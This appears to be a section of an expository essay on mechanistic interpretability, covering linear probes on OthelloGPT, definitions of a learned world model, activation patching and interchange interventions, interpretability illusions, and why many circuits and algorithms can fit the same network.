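Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested a stronger baseline that takes into account who placed each disc but ignores later changes of colour. It got 80% of squares right, compared with 74% for the linear black-and-white probe. When the squares were coded as mine, yours or empty, the baseline got 81% right and the linear probe 99%. Only the second probe gives good evidence that the activations reflect the changes of colour.

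*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) studied the same network, removing the directions that a linear probe had used for each square and training a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three answers. The network therefore seems to hold no second copy of the board that a linear probe could read, though one that only a non-linear probe could read might remain. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes on this network that separate legal moves from illegal ones and also distinguish illegal moves that are on an occupied square, fail to trap a disc or are out of turn.

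Li and colleagues had concluded that any representation of the board in the network wasn't in a simple linear form. That was true of the variable they had chosen, but not of a closely related one. Nanda and colleagues warn about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, since black and white seem natural to a person looking at a board. They also imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a unit whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. That unit represents distance non-linearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's formula uses.

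So researchers partly decide what they find by choosing what to look for, but they can't find just anything. Nobody could have known before running the probe that "mine" would work so well, and a recoding that doesn't fit the network will fail on new games. However, a failed probe may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong variable.

### When a read-out counts as a world model

Researchers often describe the Othello result as evidence of a "world model", a term that people use in many different ways. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition based on probing. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a living room. The room is the world, and a camera turns its state $w$ into an image, $\alpha(w)$. The first part of a network, $f_1$, turns the image into activations. The activations contain a model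 of the world if a read-out function $g$ recovers something like the robot's position on a floor plan, $\varphi(w)$:

$$g(f_1(\alpha(w)))=\varphi(w).$$

Without further limits, every network would satisfy the definition, because we could pick any function of the activations as $g$ and define $\varphi$ as its output. The definition therefore requires $g$ to come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear ones, and $\varphi$ to be simple too, such as something a person can describe. In practice the equation only has to hold approximately.

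The definition also separates the world from the data, because the data may already contain the model. A world model counts as *learned* only if no comparably simple function of the input gives the same result. In Othello, a linear function of the moves shows which squares are occupied, so a probe that found only the empty squares would not be evidence of a learned model. In general, though, no linear function of the moves gives the colours of the discs. A world model counts as *emergent* only if no simple function of the network's output gives it, so a board found inside a network trained to output boards would not count.

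The first of these conditions is harder to meet in language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes could read the locations of places from the activations of the language model Llama-2. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg reply that statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography, so showing that the network had learned its own model would take more work.

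Garg tested how well a place's name predicts its location. Counts of short letter sequences in the names explained 61% of the variation in location worldwide. The published probes did better, also explaining roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the rest. Within New York City, though, the names explained 33% and the probes of two versions of Llama-2 explained 22% and 36%, so those probes are not evidence that the models have a map of the city. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social class did no better than a classifier that read the conversation itself. The conversations came from role-play written to reveal these attributes, so this doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of them. Probes for whether a statement is true did much better than a classifier trained only on the wording. They scored 97% when trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish translations,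 while the classifier was at chance.

### Strong and weak signals

How easily researchers can detect a variable doesn't always show how much it matters to the network. Suppose two variables, $x$ and $y$, are each either 1 or −1. One unit's activation is $10x$ and another's is $0.1y$. A unit in the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10:

$$0.1(10x)+10(0.1y)=x+y.$$

The two variables contribute equally to the result, but $x$ accounts for 99.99% of the variance in the earlier layer. A plot of the main directions in which the activations vary will show $x" but not $y$. A linear probe can read both, but it needs a much larger weight for $y$, and researchers sometimes penalise large weights to stop a probe from memorising. This is a small case of mimicry, because a weak signal followed by a large weight has the same effect as a strong signal followed by a small one.

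The problem also affects comparisons between whole networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object that probes don't show how information is arranged across a network. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for a linear map to align one model's activations with another's. The aligned activations were very similar, which they consider stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. But much of that similarity could come from the strongest signals in the activations, which might not include the colours of the discs. As with the "Platonic representation hypothesis", agreement between networks also doesn't settle what their states represent.

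### From available information to representation

If a probe succeeds on new inputs, beats a suitable control and does better than a prediction from the input alone, the activations contain the information in a form that simple processing could use, but the later layers may not use it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a network whose activations fall into two groups, where the first contains a world model and the rest of the network uses only the second. A probe of the first group would work perfectly. They add that with hundreds of activations to choose from, some linear function will probably pick out some simple fact about the world, whether or not the network uses it.

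Even the Othello network may not base every prediction on the board. Nanda and colleagues looked for the first layer where they could read out all 64 squares correctly and the first where they could read out the legal moves. From about halfway through a game, they could often read out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Late in a game, more of the empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have simpler ways to find them without the whole board.

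The version that Li and colleagues trained on about 140,000 championship games is also in doubt. Cao and colleagues cite work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues showing that this version can accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. They conclude that near-perfect board read-outs are compatible with memorised patterns of moves. The conclusion may be right, but this network is a poor example, since even non-linear probes misread at least 9% of the squares. As with brain recordings, researchers have to alter the activations to find out whether the network uses what a probe reads.

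Even if the network uses the activations, that would not settle what they are about. A computer generated the 20 million random games, so there were never any discs or boards for the network to represent, except in an abstract sense. The moves so far completely determine the position, so every activation that fits "this square holds one of my discs" fits some description of the list of moves equally well. We can't use a probe to determine which of the two descriptions gives the content.

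*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) retells an analogy in which two people play Othello and call out their moves. An unseen listener starts calling out legal moves too, and the players later find that the listener has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches their board. It is hard to doubt that the seeds stand for the discs. With the neural network, however, the researchers made the grid themselves, by training a probe for each square and arranging the answers in eight rows of eight. The probes would have been just as accurate with the answers written in a single line.

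## What changes when a network's internal states are altered

Suppose someone secretly moved a seed on the listener's grid, and the listener's next call was legal on the altered grid but not on the players' board. This would show that the listener was using the grid. Li and colleagues did the equivalent with the Othello network. They changed its activations until the probe classified a disc as a different colour, and the network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the changed board. Such a deliberate change is called an *intervention*. An intervention can show that certain activations affect a network's output, but it takes more care to show that they do so because of the information they carry.

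### Ways to change an activation

The simplest intervention is to set some activations to zero. If the network then does worse at a task, the activations mattered for that task. But a unit's activation may never normally be zero. Suppose it is 10 for every input, and the next layer relies on receiving that 10. The unit carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero would still disrupt the layers that follow.

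Researchers can instead replace an activation with its average over many inputs. In this example the average is 10, so nothing would change. Averaging removes only what varies from one input to the next. It can still produce an unnatural value. A unit that is at 0 for half of all inputs and at 20 for the rest is never at its average of 10.

A third option is to copy in activations from a run on a different input, which is called *activation patching* or an *interchange intervention*. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers save one component's activations from this run, then substitute them for the same component's activations when the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps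 it recall where landmarks are. The component does take the copied values on a real input, but they may never normally occur alongside the activations around them.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping

Researchers can use such swaps to test a claim about the steps in a network's computation. Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and someone claims that its first hidden unit computes $a+b$ before a later step adds $c$. Researchers can't test this claim from the network's answers alone, because a network that computed $b+c$ first would give the same sums.

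A network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, outputs 6 when given 1, 2 and 3. When it is given 4, 5 and 6, $a+b$ is 9. If the first unit represents $a+b$, as claimed, copying its activation from the second run into the first run will replace 3 with 9 and leave $c$ at 3. The network should then output 12, rather than 6 or 15, the correct sums for the two inputs.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the proposed algorithm predicts. The table shows three networks that all add correctly. The last column assumes we choose each number at random from 0 to 9 and try every possible swap.

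| First unit | Second unit | Output | Answer after the swap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | $c$ | Sum of the units | 12 | 100% |
| $a$ | $b+c$ | Sum of the units | 9 | 10% |
| $a+b$ | $a+b+2c$ | Half the sum of the units | 9 | 6.7% |

The second network doesn't compute $a+b$, but it still scores 10% because the two inputs have the same $b$ one time in ten. We therefore learn little from an accuracy score until we know what a wrong hypothesis would score.

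The third network scores even lower, although its first unit holds exactly $a+b$ and a probe could read it perfectly. The second unit also depends on $a+b$, so the swap changes only part of what the network uses. Adding 6 to both units would give the predicted 12. Low accuracy may therefore mean that the researcher changed the wrong set of activations. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network in which one variable of the algorithm, whether two inputs are equal, corresponds to whether two units have equal activations.

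Swaps can thus distinguish between theories that predict the same behaviour. Anderson thought psychologists couldn't do this without evidence from the brain. But swaps don't settle how the network codes the number. If the first unit held twice $a+b$ and the output step halved it, every swap would give the same result, because a swap copies the activation whatever its code.

### Neurons that matter, and neurons that carry an answer

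Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a case where zeroing and swapping gave opposite impressions of the same units. Yavuz asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Yavuz selected 12 units, or neurons, by how much zeroing them reduced the *margin*, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one.

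Zeroing all 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. Zeroing the same 12 had a similar effect on rephrased questions and cut the margin by 24% on ten new ones. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% at most. The neurons did nearly the same thing on every question, with activations that were typically about 2.5 in size and differed from their average by only about 0.12. The zeroing results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that these neurons help the model recall capitals.

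These neurons resemble a radio's power supply. Unplugging it stops the news, but replacing it with one from another radio doesn't change the news. The neurons matter causally, but there is no sign that they carry information about which city is the answer. They may still carry information that all the questions share, such as that the model must choose between two options. Swaps among these questions couldn't reveal such shared information.

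Yavuz then gave three slightly larger models questions that take two steps to answer. The company Goodfire had reported that a much larger model, when asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, answered "Simba", the main character, instead of "Scar", the killer, after 18 neurons were removed. Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons must be removed to cause such a change, and whether removing other neurons could also cause it.

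For each question that a model could answer, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a prompt asking only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The model then began its answer with the intermediate name, which answers that first step, on 9 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 9 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect. The swap typically raised the score for the intermediate name as well as lowering the score for the right answer, so it did more than break the model's reasoning.

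The margin is the score for "Scar" minus the score for "Simba", so a fall of more than 100% makes the model prefer "Simba". Some of the effect was disruption, though, because copying from a different two-step question into the same neurons still typically cut the margin by 85% to 92%. These neurons are better candidates for carrying content than those in the capitals experiment, but Yavuz doesn't claim that they carry only the intermediate name.

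Changing the model's answer also didn't require altering all 12 neurons. Yavuz tested all $2^{12}=4{,}096$ subsets of them. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference alone on 3 of the 10 questions where the whole group changed it in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. In those cases no single neuron was essential to the change, so showing that one group of neurons can change the answer doesn't establish that the group is *the* place where the model stores the name.

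These counts of separate subsets come from the scores for the first word of each answer, and Yavuz did not check them against the text the models would produce. Separate subsets were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4 and for 4 of the 13 with higher margins. This pattern needs testing again, because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and the study was small and done by one researcher.

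### Three conditions for a representation

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers a way to combine the evidence from probes and interventions. She proposes three conditions for a network's activations to represent a property of its input, such as whether a word is a noun:

1. The activations carry information about the property.
2. The network uses that information to perform its task.
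3. The activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She treats these as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a complete definition, and she turns each into a test. The first test requires a probe to succeed on new inputs. The neurons from the capitals experiment would probably fail it as representations of a city, because their activations barely change and so give a probe little information.

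A researcher can change a network's activations so that probes predict one property with less confidence, while probes for other properties give the same readings as before. The network should then do worse, and its errors should involve that property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the intervention reduces only the model's confidence that the subject is singular, both figures should move towards 50%. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has disturbed something else, probably the tense.

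The third condition applies to mistakes. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a possible explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher can alter the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, while keeping their other outputs unchanged. If BERT then becomes more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, that supports the explanation.

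*Representation in large language models* (2025) largely agrees with Harding about information and use but drops the third condition, misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. This may be a good reason not to require an observed mistake before calling a state a representation. But a state that could not be wrong even in principle would be like a tree's rings, which carry information about the tree's age without representing it.

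#### When erasing removes too much

Some researchers test whether a network uses a property by trying to erase it from the activations. They train a linear probe to detect the property, remove the directions the probe relies on, and repeat with a new probe on what is left until no linear probe succeeds. Harding objects that this method removes only what a linear probe can read, so a non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property. Harding adds that the method may also damage information about other properties.

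Suppose a layer has two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$. One probe classifies a word as a noun if $h_1$ is positive, and another classifies it as plural if $h_1+h_2$ is positive. For the word "waltzes" the activations are 3 and −1, so the noun score is 3 and the plural score is 2. Erasing the noun direction sets $h_1$ to zero, which lowers the plural score to −1. If the model now follows the word with "is" instead of "are", we can't tell whether it uses the information that "waltzes" is a noun, because the plural score changed too. A better intervention would lower $h_1$ to 1.5 and raise $h_2$ to 0.5, which makes the noun classification less certain and keeps the plural score at 2.

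Copying activations from another input avoids choosing a direction to erase, but Harding finds problems with this method too. The two inputs should differ only in the property under test, which is hard to arrange outside simple examples. The method also assumes that the network represents the second input correctly. If BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb in both sentences, copying activations from one to the other can't correct the mistake.

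Researchers may sometimes be unable to change one property without changing another, because the two went together in the training data. Harding says it may then be indeterminate, not just unknown, which of them the activations represent. This assumes that how the network uses the activations determines what they represent. A teleosemanticist might still say that the activations represent only one of the properties, if that property alone explained why training favoured the network's behaviour.

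### Switching on an unused pathway

Researchers often want to copy only part of a component's activations, since one component may carry several properties. They can choose a single direction and copy only how far the activations extend along it. A computer can search for the direction that makes the swap work best. Makelov and colleagues warn that such a search can find a direction that changes the output as predicted even though the network doesn't normally use it.

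They show this with a network that simply outputs its input, $x$. It has three hidden units. The first has activation $x$, but nothing reads it. The second is always 0, though the output would change if it weren't. The third has activation $x$ and passes it on. The output is therefore

$$y=2h_2+h_3=2\times0+x=x.$$

We can also copy along the direction that combines the first two units equally, which replaces $h_1+h_2$ and leaves $h_1-h_2$ and $h_3$ unchanged. If the input is 2 and we copy from a run where it was 6, the sum $h_1+h_2$ goes from 2 to 6 and the difference stays at 2, so $h_1$ becomes 4 and $h_2$ becomes 2. The output is $2\times2+2=6$, the same as if we had copied the third unit. But this swap works by activating the second unit, which is 0 for every real input.

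Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model that can work out who receives something. If a sentence mentions Mary and John visiting a shop and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model completes it with "Mary". Earlier research had found that components in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later components use this signal to pick the other name. One part of layer 8 had seemed to contribute very little, but they found a direction in it along which swapping activations reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%. Copying *all* of that part's activations didn't reduce the preference at all.

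To find out why, they removed from the direction everything that couldn't affect later layers. The reduction fell from 47% to 14%, though it should have barely changed if the direction had carried the signal. They then tested a direction in the *residual stream*, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. The reduction was 141%, enough to make the model score the wrong name higher on average, and it was still 128% after the same removal. They concluded that this second direction was genuine. The misleading direction had changed only 4% of the model's answers, so counting changed answers alone would have hidden most of the problem.

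The effect may also explain why researchers can change a language model's output about a fact by editing weights that don't seem to store it, as Peter Hase and colleagues had found. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit can work by activating an unused pathway, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the fact.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitively good explanations can count as illusions by this definition, and that the examples in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. The three-unit network helps to show why the definition is disputed. Call the sum of the first two units $u$ and their difference $d$. Since $2h_2=u-d$, the output is

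$$y=u-d+h_3.$$

For every normal input, all three terms equal $x$, so the output is $x-x+x$. We can say that $u$ and $d$ cancel and $h_3$ carries the input, or that $d$ and $h_3$ cancel and $u$ carries it. Under the second description, the supposedly misleading direction is the genuine one. Which pathway counts as unused depends on how we divide up the activations, just as the same behaviour was divided up differently in Anderson's rival models.

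Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, whose distinctions they call artificial. They reply that a similar redescription of a real model would have to mix activations from different components, and they think it implausible that so many layers contain pairs of signals that exactly cancel. That is a reasonable ground for preferring one description, but it relies on the network's physical layout as well as on the swaps' effects.

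### Swapping a spider for an ant

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported interventions on several Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change to the residual stream at a given layer would affect the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. They averaged the results over 1,000 passages to get one direction per word, such as "spider" or "ant".

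Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but it shows up strongly in the middle layers. When researchers swapped the amounts along the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, the model answered 6. They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the predicted answer in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%.

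The "spider" direction might have contained part of the answer, so that replacing it directly introduced some of the new answer, 6. To test this, the researchers also swapped the directions for the answers themselves. If the animal swap had worked only through a hidden answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model identified the animal before working out the number of legs.

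A state that represents a country should also be useful for answering more than one question about it. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model changed its answers about the capital, language and continent to match. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the predicted answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. The swaps failed more often when the original word had been only weakly present. These results are equally consistent with the state representing France and with it representing the word "France".

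The researchers also tested whether the effect could depend on something other than the word directions. They built a separate direction for each intermediate answer by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. The word directions accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variation in these new directions. Swapping only that part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the rest changed it on 28%. When they swapped the rest but held the relevant word directions at their normal values, the answer changed on only 6%. Most of the effect therefore went through the word directions, even though they made up little of the activations. This is a stronger control than a successful swap alone, but it doesn't show that the model would ever produce the altered activations itself.

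Another experiment removed the ten strongest word directions at each point in the text, except those for words that Sonnet 4.5 was about to say. At the heaviest setting, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but it could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions nearly as well as before. It also coped better with mathematics problems when it could write out the steps, perhaps because it did not have to keep them all in its activations.

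Passages in Spanish gave the clearest evidence that information can be available in a model's activations without being used for a given task. One experiment swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a question about the passage. This changed its answer about the language from Spanish to French, and its example of a famous author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected inserted French sentences. Across eight passages, "Spanish" was about equally easy to read from the activations in all these tasks, yet changing it affected only the answers that required the model to name the language or reason from it.

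## How many explanations fit the same network

Suppose a theatre charges £3 for an adult and £1 for a child, and a small network works out the bill. Its two hidden units hold the number of adults, $a$, and the number of children, $c$, and its output is $3a+c$. For five adults and two children, the hidden activations are 5 and 2, and the bill is £17.

In another network, the hidden units hold the size of the group, $a+c$, and the number of adults minus the number of children, $a-c$. The output is twice the group size plus this difference. For the same family, the hidden activations are 7 and 3, and the bill is again $2\times7+3=17$. Both networks compute the same bill for every group.

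These networks are purely linear, so we can write each one as a product of matrices. If $W_1$ holds the weights from the inputs to the hidden units and $W_2$ holds those from the hidden units to the output, then $y=W_2W_1x$. For any matrix $A$ that has an inverse,

$$W_2W_1x=(W_2A^{-1})(AW_1)x.$$

The hidden activations change from $W_1x$ to $AW_1x$, and the output stays the same. To get from the first ticket network to the second, we use

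$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2A^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\end{pmatrix}\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is Anderson's construction with $A$ in place of his translation rule $f$. The new first layer translates into the new code, and the new second layer translates back. There are infinitely many choices of $A$.

Anderson was writing about psychologists who see only responses, whereas anyone who has the network can read its weights and see whether a hidden unit holds the number of adults or the size of the group. But how to describe the network remains an open question. In the adults-and-children network, a linear probe can read the group size by adding the two activations, and an intervention can change it. To raise the group size by 2 without changing the surplus, we add 1 to each unit. The bill goes up by £4, as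 the rule "double the group size and add the surplus" predicts. So this description passes both the probe and intervention tests, even though the network has no unit for group size.

Non-linear functions give us some reason to prefer the units' own values, because most networks apply such a function to each unit separately. Suppose the hidden units turn negative values into zero. This makes no difference to the adults-and-children network, but the other network now fails whenever there are more children than adults. For two adults and five children, the surplus of −3 becomes 0, and the bill is £14 instead of £11. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that some changes still never affect the output. We can put the units in a different order or, with this function, multiply what goes into a unit by a positive number and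 divide what comes out by the same number. Non-linear functions therefore rule out most ways of rebuilding a network with a different code, but we can still describe the activations it already has as sums and differences.

### Same output, different organisation

The two ticket networks respond differently when someone changes a weight. Suppose the theatre raises the adult price to £4. In the adults-and-children network, we change one weight from 3 to 4. In the other network, the adult price is the sum of the two output weights and the child price is their difference, so changing either weight alone alters both prices. To raise the adult price and leave the child price unchanged, we have to raise both weights by 0.5.

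Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that ordinary training often leaves networks badly organised inside, even when their outputs are good. They hypothesise that the representations tend to be *fractured*, with information that belongs together split into redundant pieces. A ticket network would be fractured if it stored one adult price for small groups and a separate copy for large ones. They hypothesise that the representations also tend to be *entangled*, so that behaviours that should be independent affect one another, as the two prices do in the group-and-surplus network. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) relates the hypothesis to evidence by pointing out that two representations can be equivalent under ordinary observation and still respond differently to interventions.

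This is a claim about what training tends to do, and researchers would have to measure many networks to establish how often it happens. But it is a good reason not to infer a tidy internal representation from good performance. The claim concerns a real difference between networks, which researchers can look for by changing weights or activations. The choice between "adults and children" and "group size and surplus", by contrast, arises even within a single network.

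### Eighty-five circuits for one small task

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether only one explanation of a network meets the usual standards. The networks were small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers first looked for circuits, the parts of a network that produce its behaviour. They tested each candidate by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. Then they tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, counting activations above a chosen cut-off as 1 and those below it as 0. An interpretation was valid if the gates matched the activations at every step. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

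An even smaller XOR network helps show where so many interpretations come from. Its first hidden unit is $h_1=x_1+x_2$. The second, $h_2$, is $x_1+x_2-1$, or zero if that is negative. The output is $h_1-2h_2$.

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, in either order | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With cut-offs at 0.5, $h_1$ is an OR gate, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and $h_2$ is an AND gate, which is 1 only if both are. We could describe the last step as either "OR is 1 and AND is 0" or "exactly one of OR and AND is 1". These rules give different outputs only when OR is 0 and AND is 1, which no input can produce. We could also choose a different cut-off for $h_1$. At 1.5, it would be an AND gate too, but this reading fails here because both hidden units would then have the same values for inputs 0 and 0 as for 0 and 1, which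 need different outputs. Such a reading might work in a network with more units.

An intervention can decide between the two rules for the last step. If we run the network on 1 and 1 but copy in $h_1$ from a run on 0 and 0, the output is $0-2=-2$. That counts as 0, as the first rule predicts, while the second predicts 1. So some of the 45,543 interpretations may disagree only about situations that never arise in normal use. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 valid interpretations, which come from only six choices of cut-offs. The four interpretations that share a choice give every unit the same value for every input. The number of circuits is also inflated, because adding a harmless connection to a circuit makes it count as a different one. But the search also missed some interpretations, because it ignored gates that might be spread across several units.

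Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They started with two algorithms for XOR, then swapped activations between runs to find units that behaved like the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. These mappings are harder to dismiss because they have passed the kind of test that separated the two rules above.

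Even here, some of the disagreement is only about labels. In the other XOR network, four of 56 candidate formulas had perfect mappings. Two of them were "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "it is not the case that both are 1 or neither is". Their steps correspond to the same units with 0 and 1 exchanged. But the location of a step was also ambiguous. Either of two units could represent "at least one input is 1", so a successful swap in one of them did not show that the variable was only there.

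#### Larger networks and more tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of units per hidden layer from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks for which they found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The researchers searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components, so the true numbers of interpretations are higher.

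In networks with three units per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of logic gates trained at once rose from one to four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity for each gate. There was no clear change from four gates to six. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of interpretations, and had no significant effect on the mappings.

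A somewhat larger network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which had only three units each before the output, contained 3,209 circuits that performed those layers' part of the task perfectly. The researchers couldn't search the earlier layers, but any valid circuit there could continue through any of those 3,209. The whole network therefore has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

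A language model has vastly more parts than these networks and learns a huge range of tasks, so the results may not carry over. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. That is fair, since the problem grows with network size. But it shrinks as a network learns more tasks, which is some reason for doubt, and nobody can count the circuits in a large model to find out which effect is stronger.

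### A map that fits any algorithm

Another source of rival explanations is the *alignment map*, the function that translates a network's activations into the variables of a simpler algorithm. Take a network whose hidden layer holds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and whose last step adds all three. It never computes $a+b$ separately, but we can define a map that translates $(a,b,c)$ into $(a+b,b,c)$. For the input 1, 2, 3, this gives (3, 2, 3). We then replace $a+b$ with 9, its value from a run on 4, 5, 6. The result, (9, 2, 3), translates back into activations of 7, 2 and 3, and the network outputs 12. An algorithm that adds $a$ and $b$ first would give the same output after the same replacement. A similar map aligns the same network perfectly with an algorithm that adds $b$ and $c$ first.

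Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a far more general result. If any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that performs the task, on five assumptions:

1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for all finite texts.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
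4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from runs on real inputs. The result depends mainly on its second and third assumptions. Because each input has its own activations, a map can act as a lookup table from those activations to whatever values the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, the map can translate the new values into any activations that make the later layers produce the predicted output. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm's steps even if the network does not.

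The theorem doesn't apply to a network that holds only $a$ and $b+c$. Its activations are the same for 1, 2, 3 as for 1, 3, 2, but $a+b$ is 3 for the first input and 4 for the second, so no map can recover $a+b$. Losing information can therefore rule out an algorithm. But Sutter and colleagues think real networks lose very little. They show that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely meet the second assumption before training if their activations have unlimited precision.

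#### Aligning networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues then trained small reversible networks to serve as maps. One experiment used the same task as Makelov and colleagues, which is to work out who receives something. Sutter and colleagues proposed an algorithm that checks whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. They tested it on language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

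Only the larger models learned the task, but the flexible maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size. The theorem does not predict this, since it assumes that the network solves the task. Training the map seems to have provided the ability that the models lacked. The largest model began to learn the task only around step 3,000 of training, but its alignment under the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start.

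In a second experiment, a small network received four inputs and judged whether the first two matched each other if and only if the last two did. Linear maps had shown the algorithm's variables clearly in the first layer but much less clearly in the third. With non-linear maps this difference disappeared, and even a network with random weights reached over 80% accuracy. However, one proposed algorithm, which keeps a copy of the first input until the end, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their map was too small for it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but finding one can still be hard.

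### Ways to narrow the choice

An obvious response is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, so they showed something about training that the most flexible maps did not. Researchers also have a reason to expect linear codes, since each layer starts by taking weighted sums of activations, which makes linearly coded information easy to use. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a fully trained large language model that has turned out to need a non-linear map. But a researcher who allows only linear maps could miss some codes. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found non-linear codes in small networks trained to repeat sequences, where a vector's direction gives a symbol's identity and its size gives the symbol's position.

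Linear maps don't guarantee a unique answer either. Both maps for the network that holds $a$, $b$ and $c$ are linear, and Méloux and colleagues found their 159 mappings by matching variables directly to sets of units. Sutter and colleagues also report that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task. An untrained network is a useful control for this kind of map, much as random labels are for probes.

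Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem differently. They accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some reversible map lets a researcher control it as the algorithm predicts, but they consider this a minimal notion of implementation that may explain very little. They think a good explanation should *generalise*, meaning that it should also predict what happens in new cases. They imagine a child who can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces have the same expression, and whether those two answers agree. If she has learned a general way of comparing things, she should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down.

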